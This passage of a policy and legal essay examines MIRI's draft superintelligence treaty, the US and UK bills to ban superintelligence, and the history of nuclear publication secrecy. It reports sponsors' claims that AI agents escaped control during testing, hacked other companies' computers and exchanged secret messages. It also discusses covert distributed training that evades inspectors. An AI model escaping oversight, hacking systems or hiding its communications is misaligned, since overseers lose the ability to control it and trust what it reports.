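The draft treaty includes a class on distributed training because someone who can spread a training run across many small sites can avoid using the large clusters that inspectors look for. Scher therefore suggests that governments may want to prohibit research that endangers the verification system, even if it doesn't make models more capable. In April 2026 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published work on catching this kind of covert training during a pause.

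The broadest class is the book-site draft's "paradigms beyond machine learning". Read literally, it includes a student's new chess program, a theorem prover, or an expert system that follows rules written by doctors, however weak the program is. The drafters argue that a ban on machine learning alone might push researchers toward approaches the definitions don't cover. They add that other approaches would probably need less compute and so be harder to detect.

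That is a good reason to let governments add new paradigms to the list, but a weak reason to ban them all in advance. The November draft moves toward letting governments add them. Its commentary says that governments could restrict brain-inspired AI, fast genetic algorithms or older rule-based AI if such research seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. It also says that the treaty's definition of AI may be too broad, and that a better one would clearly exclude spellcheckers and image recognition.

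The drafters concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea" and that the ban might have to be "somewhat broad within AI". They hope that it will do negligible damage in other fields. This hope is more plausible for the November draft, which exempts applications, than for the earlier one.

### Controlled, Banned, and who decides

Whether a paper on a restricted subject is illegal to publish depends on how the Research Controls division of the treaty's international body classifies the research. The division sorts Restricted Research into Controlled and Banned. Governments must monitor Controlled Research and make it available to the division for review. They must prevent Banned Research and may not share it, "including by funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing" and a few other activities.

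Neither draft gives a test for telling Controlled Research from Banned Research, so a researcher could read the whole treaty and still not know whether she may post her paper. The word "teaching" raises a similar problem for universities, because Article VIII doesn't specify what happens to a method that is already in textbooks when the division bans it.

The division can also change the classes and move the line between Controlled and Banned. It may do so because conditions have changed, or because a researcher, an organization or a member state has asked. When waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General of the international body can redraw the boundaries immediately, for up to thirty days. After that an Executive Council must approve the change:

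- In the book-site draft, the council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If they cannot agree within 24 hours, a majority decides.
- In the November draft, the council initially consists of only the United States and China, and either can veto the change.

This speed suits a treaty about a fast-moving technology but is awkward for criminal law. If a national statute simply referred to the division's list, publishing a method could become a crime overnight. A legislature could avoid this by approving each change itself, but it would lose much of the speed.

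The arrangement has one advantage over an ordinary statute. The division must answer researchers' questions about where the boundaries are, so the researcher could find out in advance instead of waiting for a jury to interpret "dramatically". But to get a useful answer, she would probably have to show an official her manuscript. If she had to wait for permission to publish, the process would begin to look like a prior restraint.

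### From the treaty to a prosecution

The clause about publishing binds only governments, so a professor who posts a banned method has not broken the treaty herself. But Article IX requires each member state to penalize researchers and organizations, and to pass or amend laws where necessary. The penalties must be proportionate to the violation and severe enough to deter people.

Article IX is loosely worded in two ways that would matter to a defendant. It requires penalties for *conducting* research but doesn't mention publishing it, and it refers to Restricted Research as a whole, which includes the Controlled kind that the treaty allows under monitoring. These are probably drafting slips. According to the commentary, Article VIII lists so many activities to make every state responsible for preventing each of them, even when a project is spread over several countries. A government that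 followed the commentary would penalize publication, but one that followed only the words of Article IX might punish just the experiments.

The November draft also has a rule that could make a publication ban less necessary. Training runs above 10^22 operations could use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors would check the code before training starts. If the researcher published her method anyway, no law-abiding developer could use it in a large run until the international body approved it, so the ban would mainly affect people training below that level or in secret.

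An American court applying strict scrutiny would probably ask why the approved list was not enough, since the list restricts how people use a method rather than what they may read. The government's best answer would be that secret projects ignore such lists, and that a published method cannot be withdrawn if it turns out to help them.

Article IX also requires each government to set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries. The commentary suggests, as possible models, the US Department of Energy's procedures for sensitive data and the rules for cleaning up after leaks of classified information. But neither draft includes a guarantee that a researcher who reports an accidental discovery will escape punishment. A legislature would be wise to add one, because otherwise reporting a discovery could mean confessing to a crime.

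The commentary warns that penalties may need to be severe and cites the fines and prison terms in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. A footnote in both versions suggests that governments might extend crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who "deliberately seeks to develop ASI at the expense of the people of Earth". (The footnote dates the Rome Statute, which codifies those crimes, to 1988 instead of 1998.) The treaty doesn't require governments to do this. The extended crime would also require purpose, so it would not cover someone who publishes a training method hoping that people will use it for medicine.

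### What the precedents show

The drafters cite three precedents for restricting research: nuclear secrecy law, secrecy orders on patents, and export rules that treat sharing technology with a foreigner as an export. They say these precedents show only that governments can put such a measure into effect, not that it will work. Nuclear secrecy law comes closest to the researcher's situation, because it can apply to information that private people produce themselves. But the drafters acknowledge that whether the law is constitutional is unresolved, since the government dropped the 1979 *Progressive* case before the Supreme Court could rule on it.

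Other examples show how to influence scientists without prosecuting them. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed to voluntary guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. After the Second World War, the United States hired German rocket engineers, which the commentary describes as controlling researchers by paying them well. These examples support funding and professional norms more than criminalizing publication.

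### Keeping track of researchers

To enforce the ban, governments would have to track people as well as papers. Article IX of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty suggests interviewing researchers, monitoring their "employment status and whereabouts", and placing auditors inside high-risk organizations. Interviews and monitoring could apply to anyone who has ever worked on a restricted topic or now works in a neighbouring area. This would include a schoolteacher who wrote one paper on optimizers as a graduate student.

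The November draft drops "and whereabouts" but keeps the monitoring of employment. It also has the United States and China conduct the interviews, which the earlier version assigned to an international agency. The researcher's own government may supervise to prevent misconduct. Chinese officials could therefore question an American professor about her work, and the draft does not specify whether she could refuse.

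How intrusive this becomes depends on how many people governments include. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, based partly on contributor lists for six models, which total 2,708 names. Perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

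The drafters think governments could track a large share of the top researchers. That may be true of the 5,000, but a publication ban would mainly affect a group much closer in size to the 70,000.

The commentary cites the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent for monitoring employment. Governments established the center in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work and in contact with foreign colleagues. The example is reassuring because the center offered scientists jobs, which is quite different from monitoring people who have not asked for anything.

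The drafters reply more broadly that the present path carries a greater risk of authoritarianism. They argue that if someone built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in existence. They also propose safeguards such as narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control between countries. The comparison will persuade people who already expect superintelligence soon, but those who doubt it will see the surveillance as a certain harm with only a speculative benefit.

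It is also unclear how well the surveillance would work. The drafters expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects with many researchers and chips, but concede that a small project on a different kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. In the 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that inspectors would struggle to separate harmless AI work from dangerous work. To help compensate, the treaty protects whistleblowers who report prohibited research, cancels confidentiality agreements that would stop them, and offers them and their families asylum.

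The drafters also expect most researchers to obey the law because they want to keep respectable jobs. This argument is stronger for publication than for research in general, because publishing a paper means letting others see it. A government could enforce a ban on open publication with far less surveillance than Article IX suggests. The intrusive measures are for finding secret research, which is much harder.

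### What happens to safety research

The drafters want a halt largely to give people time to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. One condition they suggest for lifting the restrictions is that the alignment field has years of demonstrated success. But Article VIII has no exemption for safety research, so a safety researcher who publishes a better way to train general-purpose models gets no special treatment. The international body can, however, authorize special training runs for safety evaluations, and the November draft exempts work on specific applications.

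Safety work and capability work often overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model using people's judgments of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it to make AI do what people want, and companies then used it to turn language models into much more useful products. Under the book-site draft's wording, a paper introducing such a method would be Restricted Research.

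The drafters do answer a related objection, that a short pause might be enough because AI systems could soon do the alignment research themselves. They reply that the first systems capable of this might not be aligned or controllable, and that relying on them would be an irresponsible gamble. That is a serious argument against building stronger models to study them, but it does not help a researcher who wants to publish a safety method that also improves training.

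The Research Controls division could help her by classifying work like hers as Controlled, so that governments would monitor it without having to stop her from publishing. The drafters could also write this into Article VIII so that safety researchers would not have to depend on the division's discretion.

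## The American and British bills to ban superintelligence

MIRI's treaty would leave each country to write its own criminal law, and legislators in the United States and Britain have already begun. On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate). In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The American bill mainly bans certain AI systems, whereas the treaty would also ban certain research. Under the American bill, prosecutors would therefore find it hard to convict someone for publishing a paper and much easier for releasing a model, while the outcome of a case over published code would be uncertain.

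### What the American bill bans

The bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The treaty's definition is similar to the second criterion but covers only destruction. In the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, disempowerment includes overthrowing the federal government.

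Sanders and Casar issued a broader summary before introducing the bill. It covered systems that match human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, and systems that someone could "easily" modify to do so. The later press release covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains, and it does not mention modification.

Suppose a company owned a lawful model and a researcher posted a cheap way to fine-tune it up to human level. Under the earlier wording, the model might then have counted as a superintelligence, even though nobody had changed it. If a later draft restored that wording, a single paper could change the legal status of models all over the country.

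Accounts differ on what the bill would ban people from doing with these systems. The sponsors' press release says "develop or deploy". Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* lists developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing. In a November 2026 article in the magazine Reason, Del Schlangen lists developing, possessing, funding and deploying, and adds that using a system inside a company counts as deploying it. Schlangen's list comes from a rule about less advanced systems, which may explain the difference. None of the lists includes publishing, although "distributing" could easily cover posting a model online, and "funding" could cover a foundation that pays for one.

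### Precursor characteristics

The less advanced systems are those with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Reason, the bill defines such a characteristic as any that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has even one of them.

The list begins with any ability to automate AI research and development or "greatly accelerate" it. It also includes the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, Casar told reporters that the bill also covers deceptive models, models that resist human control, and AI that could help design nuclear or biological weapons. He was probably describing other items on the list.

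This rule works like a preparatory offence, because a person can break it even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. But the early step it punishes is making or holding a dangerous system. It doesn't cover the university researcher's paper, because the characteristic has to belong to an AI system. This is so even though the paper might well lead to superintelligence in the ordinary sense and might greatly accelerate AI research.

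The scope of the ban depends largely on whether the six characteristics are a complete list or only examples. If they are examples, a prosecutor could argue that better reasoning or a longer memory "could lead to" superintelligence too, which would make almost any improved model illegal. A court would probably resist this argument, because criminal laws must give people fair warning and judges often interpret a general phrase in light of the specific examples beside it.

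### The pause at 10^25 operations

Stan reports that the bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained using 10^25 or more operations. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to give regulators full access to its systems, staff and facilities, according to Scripps News.

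The threshold of 10^25 is ten times the treaty's limit on training runs. A company could use three times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 took and still be below it. The researcher's own experiments would fall far below it. By the treaty drafters' figures, a cluster of eight H100 chips would need about 40 years to reach it.

Her paper could still weaken the pause. If a model used to take 1.6 × 10^25 operations to train, a company using her method could train it with 8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

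MIRI would address this problem by restricting research, and Miotti would keep lowering the cap. The American bill's precursor rule addresses it differently, by banning any model that can automate AI research, however little compute the developer used to train it.

This makes a publication ban less necessary. Under strict scrutiny, a defendant could argue that the precursor rule is a less restrictive way to stop dangerous models. The government could reply that the rule depends on somebody testing the model. A developer working in secret would not invite inspectors to do that, but could still read the defendant's published paper.

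### Who could go to prison

Some violators, though apparently not all, could get up to 20 years in prison. Tom's Guide describes the people at risk as "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals" who recklessly break the law. Scripps News calls them "executives or rogue actors". Under either description, an engineer who follows her employer's instructions might avoid prison, while somebody doing the same work alone might not. A professor has an employer, but it isn't an AI company, so whether she counts as unaffiliated depends on how the statute defines the term.

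Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that this would force a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. Tom's Guide reports that the government could also seize intellectual property connected with a violation, and Scripps News reports that companies could have to surrender their technology for destruction. Destruction makes sense for a model if the company holds the only copies, but it would achieve nothing for a method the company had already published.

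Recklessness is easier for prosecutors to prove than purpose or knowledge. A developer would be reckless if, for example, she saw test results suggesting that her model could automate AI research and released it anyway without a good reason. But the prosecution would still have to prove that she did something the bill forbids. A researcher does not develop or deploy a system by publishing a paper, even if she recklessly ignores the chance that strangers will misuse it. If Congress extended the offence to papers, the new law would also have to satisfy the constitutional limits on punishing reckless speech.

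### Posting a method, releasing code and releasing weights

If the bill became law and the researcher posted her training method, the prosecution's best argument would be that she helped "develop" every system that used it. This is true in the loose sense that the people who invented the Transformer helped develop GPT-2, although they worked for a rival company.

A court would be unlikely to read "develop" so broadly that a professor could become a felon because of what a stranger did with her work years later. In Reason's list, the word appears with "possess", "fund" and "deploy", which are all things a person does with a particular system. Courts also tend to resolve serious ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, and they avoid interpretations that raise constitutional problems when another reasonable one is available.

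The sponsors' press release does not mention scientific publication or an exemption for it. An express exemption would be useful even if a court would probably reach the same result without one, because few scientists would risk 20 years in prison on their guess about how judges will interpret a verb in the bill.

Prosecutors could also charge her with aiding someone else's violation. A general federal statute makes it a crime to aid any federal offence, so the bill would not need its own clause on aiding. But a public paper written in the hope of improving medicine is poor evidence that she meant to help someone commit a crime.

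Releasing code is more complicated because programs differ in what they do. A training script contains instructions for adjusting a model's parameters. It can't hack into a computer or design an experiment, and a model that could do those things doesn't exist until someone runs the script on a lot of data. The script is more convenient than the paper, but the bill seems to treat them much the same way.

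Other programs make an existing model more capable without training it. For example, a student might write software that prompts a language model to propose an experiment, runs the experiment, gives the model the results and prompts it for another. Together, the software and the model might have the capacity to automate AI research. The student would then have developed a banned system without training anything, and releasing the software might count as deploying or distributing that system.

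It is unclear how much research a program would have to automate. Programmers have long used software to search for good training settings, such as how quickly a model should adjust its parameters. Greenblatt's example of finding better training data by trial and error would need only a slightly more elaborate program. If automating any part of research were enough, much ordinary software would be illegal. The bill refers to "the process of artificial intelligence research and development", which suggests something closer to the whole process, but a court would have to decide how close.

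Publishing model weights is the easiest case to prosecute. If a trained model has a listed characteristic, a developer who posts its weights has almost certainly developed, possessed and distributed a banned system. People who download the weights also possess the system, and the developer cannot recall their copies.

A model might also become illegal after its release. Suppose a developer tests a model carefully, finds none of the six characteristics and posts the weights. A year later, someone publishes a paper showing a better way to connect the model to other software, and it can now automate AI research. The developer was not reckless when she released it, but anyone who learns of the new ability and keeps a copy might now be breaking the law. The later paper would have caused this, but publishing it might not have been an offence.

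The bill is therefore strictest about model weights, which Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect. If they are right, the government could defend most of the bill without justifying a ban on scientific papers.

### Attempts and circumvention

The bill might come closer to covering publication through its rules on evasion. Sanders and Casar want to penalize anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent the pauses and prohibitions". The word "attempts" matters because trying to commit a federal crime is punishable only where Congress says so. But it would make little difference to a researcher who only publishes, since she isn't trying to build anything.

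The word "circumvent" is more worrying for her. The company that used her method to stay below 10^25 operations got the model it wanted during a pause meant to stop such models. A prosecutor might call that circumvention. The company would reply that people normally obey a limit by staying below it, and it would probably win, because otherwise every improvement in efficiency would look like evasion. If the company's training run was lawful, the researcher has not helped anyone commit a crime.

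Publishing a paper about hiding a training run would carry a greater risk of prosecution. If a developer hides a run of 2 × 10^25 operations from regulators by splitting it among a hundred small sites, the run as a whole is still over the threshold. Somebody who writes a guide to doing this for developers who want to avoid the pause looks much more like an accomplice than the university researcher does.

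Even here, the sponsors' wording refers to people who circumvent the law, not people who explain how to. Congress could also prohibit supplying the means, as it did in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which bans distributing certain tools for breaking copy protection as well as breaking it. A similar clause in this bill would put researchers who work on distributed training at much greater risk.

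### Arguments for and against the bill

The sponsors' case is mostly about the conduct of large companies. When they announced the bill on September 3, they said OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged that their systems had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' computers. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 AI agents exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages in the OpenAI case, and the company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The sponsors added that all three companies had promised to halt or pause development if safety required it, but had not taken meaningful steps to honour the promise.

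Some people inside the industry agree with them. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and said that "we shouldn't be playing such games." Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

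These are good reasons to regulate what companies build and how they test it. They explain why the bill would cover systems that a company uses only internally, since the OpenAI agents broke out during testing. They are much weaker reasons to punish academics for publishing papers, and the sponsors haven't asked for that.

The most general criticism came from Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank (ITIF 2026). He called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. The sponsors would presumably answer that weaker systems can provide many of these benefits, and that no such benefit is worth a serious risk of extinction. That answer is more convincing to people who think extinction is more likely.

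Schlangen's criticism in Reason is more specific. He objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That alone is not a strong objection, since the law often bans possession of dangerous things before anyone gets hurt. His better point is that the bill might already cover the leading models, although Casar told reporters, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT." The sponsors said in their press release that current AI models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the bill's list of precursor characteristics.

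The sponsors could try to reconcile these statements. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model by making it worse at the forbidden task. This could work for hacking or weapons design. It would be much harder for AI research, because a model helps with research largely through its skill at programming and mathematics, which are also what customers pay for.

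It is also unclear how much help counts as "greatly" accelerating research. Reason reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speedup to the use of AI in research and development. Lawyers could argue about whether a doubling is enough. Schlangen notes that they would have less to argue about if the system could "automate" the work, because the bill doesn't qualify that word.

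If he is right about current models, the bill could affect the university researcher a lot without making her paper illegal. She and the engineers who might have used her method would lose access to any AI assistant capable enough to count as a precursor. Capability research would slow down because people had worse tools, though they could still publish their findings.

The bill has little chance of passing in the current Congress. Tom's Guide reports that it remains in committee, and the Los Angeles Times reports that the Republican majority has had difficulty agreeing on even milder regulation. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence," as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The sponsors want Democrats to make the bill a top priority if they win back both chambers in the November midterms.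 Since bills expire at the end of each Congress, Sanders and Casar would have to introduce it again in 2027.

Two bipartisan proposals with more modest aims would regulate how companies manage their models. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models, and the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits of AI companies, according to Scripps News.

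### Casar's narrower bill

Casar has since suggested a smaller bill that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. Reason reports that, in an interview released on November 11, he said such a "skinny bill" would be "a really important priority" in the next Congress and might attract some Republicans. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

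That Act is not much help, because it uses "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, according to Schlangen. The closest thing to a definition is the first precursor characteristic, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. A skinny bill would therefore keep the part of the larger bill closest to ordinary scientific work.

Its effect on researchers would depend on how Congress defined recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams describes as models building more advanced versions of themselves "without human input". Companies could easily avoid a ban limited to that by having an employee approve each step, and such a ban would not restrict human researchers. A ban on any AI that greatly accelerates research would be much harder to avoid, but it might cover the coding assistants that thousands of academics use.

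Congress could instead ban developers from letting an AI system train its successor without the government's permission. This would target a specific act by a company, so a scientist could still publish a better training method. Someone who released a working automated researcher would still be at legal risk, because other people could use it to do what the law forbids.

### The British bill

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the British bill with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* lists three aims: to prohibit the development of superintelligence in the United Kingdom, to "monitor and restrict the precursors" to it, and to take a first step toward British leadership of negotiations on an international agreement.

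Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, meaning it comes from an individual MP, not the government. Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Campaigners often use them to get an issue discussed or persuade the government to act.

The word "precursors" in ControlAI's description matters most to a researcher. In the American bill, a precursor is a characteristic of an AI system, while in MIRI's treaty the "precursor steps" toward superintelligence are activities, and the treaty restricts research separately. ControlAI's short description fits either meaning. The researcher's paper is probably safe if the British precursors are dangerous systems, but if they include the methods for building such systems, the government might monitor her work or stop her from publishing it.

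Even a ban that covered only building superintelligence would have wider consequences in England than in the United States, because England's general law on assisting crime is broader. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person commits an offence by doing something that could assist a crime, if she believes that the crime will be committed and that her act will assist it. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that she wanted the crime to happen or that anyone went on to commit it.

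A researcher in London who posted her method, convinced that a British laboratory would use it to build a superintelligence, could therefore be charged even if the new law never mentioned papers. Few researchers would be that certain, and believing that somebody *might* use the method this way is not enough. The Act also gives her a defence if she acted reasonably. But if a scientist had publicly predicted that the next big improvement in training would lead straight to superintelligence, and then published such an improvement, prosecutors could use the prediction as evidence of what the scientist believed.

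## Nuclear secrecy and the 1979 hydrogen-bomb injunction

The bills in Congress and Parliament would affect a published paper only indirectly, if at all. Under the American Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, a person can commit a crime by publishing certain facts about nuclear weapons, even if they worked those facts out alone from public sources. In 1979 a federal judge relied on the Act to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. MIRI's treaty proposal cites the Act as a precedent. Physicists had tried to keep nuclear research secret before any such law existed, and their experience helps show what withholding papers can achieve.

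### The fission papers

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, sought nuclear secrecy years before anyone knew how to release nuclear energy. In 1933 he thought of the chain reaction, in which each nuclear reaction releases particles that set off more reactions. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Britain's leading physicists responded coolly, according to the historian Spencer Weart's 1976 article *Scientists with a secret*. They considered secrecy foreign to science and thought the chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the versions Szilard then had in mind.

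The idea of a neutron chain reaction became much more plausible after December 1938, when German chemists discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms by neutrons. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that only Szilard and one Soviet physicist had thought of it in the previous six years. Once the news of fission was out, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of it independently within about a week. Szilard's silence was effective only until others published the discovery that made his idea obvious.

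Szilard asked Fermi, then at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" He put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 percent, and their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that this was not a remote possibility if people might die of it. Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

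In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris that physicists might want to withhold results if fission turned out to release neutrons, and that he might send a cable once they had agreed on something. No cable had come by mid-March, when Joliot-Curie's team published its finding that fission does release neutrons. Physicists at Columbia had made the same discovery and sent it to the *Physical Review*, but asked the journal to delay printing.

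At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the French with a fuller plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. In the meantime, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers, and Szilard's friends enlisted the editor of the *Physical Review*.

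Joliot-Curie refused, cabling "my opinion is to publish now." Weart gives several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact. If others published first, his team might lose the credit and the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He also doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. The French had probably also seen an American news release that wrongly credited the French discovery to the Washington group and made the secret seem already out.

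On April 22 the French team published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. According to Ord, German officials held a secret meeting on fission a week later and immediately began a project in the war office. Szilard's plan needed the cooperation of all the important laboratories, and he had persuaded only most of them.

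### What the physicists withheld in 1940

The second attempt went better. Szilard began with his own paper, finished in February 1940, in which he argued that a nuclear reactor would probably work. He sent it to the *Physical Review* and asked the editor not to print it. He then persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

Fermi and Anderson had meanwhile measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and graphite, a form of carbon, was the only candidate that looked practical. The result was favorable. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping it secret, but George Pegram, the head of the physics department, eventually persuaded him to keep it secret.

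In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new element, later named plutonium, which could also undergo fission. Turner had thought the paper too speculative to do harm, but Weart considers it a description of the easiest route to a bomb. Turner agreed to withhold it, but the *Physical Review* soon printed a paper from Berkeley reporting the first step on the same route. The Berkeley physicists had not realized that their work was related to fission.

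Protests from scientists as far away as Britain helped the physicist Gregory Breit set up a voluntary system. Journal editors sent papers about fission to his committee, which released the harmless ones and circulated the others to a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement. The practice outlasted the committee's early work. Glenn Seaborg's team submitted its discovery of plutonium to the *Physical Review* in two letters, but the details did not appear until after the war, according to a book review in Inference.

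Historians disagree about how much this achieved. Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, doubt that the number was so important. They argue that German graphite really was too impure for a reactor, and that the Americans succeeded because they had a purer raw material, not because they understood the physics better. The German physicist Walther Bothe blamed carbon itself, and the American figure would have shown him that impurities were the problem. A colleague found the impurities a few months later anyway, but Germany had already lost its American supply of the purer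 material. Publication might have made the Germans look harder for better graphite, but it could not have restored that supply.

The secrecy also helped alert the Soviet Union to the Western bomb project. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union start building one. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short account of his life, says the army recalled him from the front in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed the Western work. Flerov had earlier helped discover a new kind of radioactivity, and the Americans' failure to respond to the discovery was another clue. The bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books quotes Igor Golovin,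 a supporter of the Soviet program, who called that silence "one of the foundations" of the belief that America was developing the bomb.

A law against publishing AI research would reveal more than silence did, because the treaty's Research Controls division would have to tell researchers which methods were banned. That list would be a good guide to the most promising methods.

MIRI took an interest in this history long before it drafted a treaty. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a study by Katja Grace of whether Szilard had reduced the danger from nuclear weapons and what the episode might teach people worried about advanced AI. The secrecy scheme's success in 1940 depended on unusual conditions. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office, the German army was defeating France, and most of the people involved knew each other.

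Some of the physicists' methods would be easier to copy. Breit's promise to preserve publication dates protected a researcher's claim to a discovery. Szilard also suggested paying young physicists extra to make up for the papers they could not publish. These arrangements might persuade the university researcher to withhold her training method, and neither requires a criminal law.

### Restricted Data

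After the war Congress replaced voluntary secrecy with a statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category of information called Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the category while allowing private companies into nuclear power. The 1954 definition covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. Information leaves the category only when the government declassifies or removes it.

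Information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, and an official has to decide to release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret." Most other government secrets are secret only because an official decided to classify them. The words "all data" in the definition contain no exception for people outside the government, so if a professor with no security clearance works out a new weapon design, the design is Restricted Data before she has shown it to anyone.

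The government has applied the category to private work. In 2001 the Department of Energy classified parts of a uranium enrichment process that an Australian company had developed on its own.

Section 2274 of title 42 of the United States Code sets the penalties for two main offences. Someone who communicates Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or to give an advantage to a foreign nation, can go to prison for life. (The 1946 Act allowed the death penalty for some people who intended to injure the country.) Someone who communicates the data with only "reason to believe" that it will have one of these effects can get up to ten years. A separate section lets the government ask a court for an order to prevent a violation.

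The ten-year offence closely resembles the preparatory offence that a legislature might write for AI research. Its mental element is easy to satisfy, at least as written, because a defendant may believe that publication will do good and still have reason to believe that a foreign government will benefit.

The university researcher would face serious legal risk if Congress copied this wording into a law about AI. She expects laboratories around the world to read her paper, so she has reason to believe it will give some foreign nation an advantage. Her hopes for medicine would not change that. She could cite *Gorin v. United States* (1941), in which the Supreme Court read similar words in the Espionage Act as requiring bad faith. If courts read the new law the same way, it would cover far fewer scientists.

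### The magazine and its article

Howard Morland was a freelance writer who opposed nuclear weapons. He was not a physicist and had no security clearance. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, asked him for an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He pieced the explanation together from published sources and interviews, and finished the article at the end of February 1979. He and his editors wanted to show that official secrecy kept citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons without making anyone safer.

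On February 27 the magazine sent the Department of Energy a copy of the article and asked it to check the technical accuracy. The department decided that a significant portion was Restricted Data. On March 2 officials met the editors and offered to help rewrite those passages so that the rest could appear. *The H-Bomb Case* recounts that Erwin Knoll, the editor, told them he was "incredulous" that someone with Morland's limited background could so easily discover such an important secret.

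The magazine declined the offer, and on March 8 the government sued. The first judge withdrew, so the case went to Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee. On March 9 he barred publication until both sides could submit evidence.

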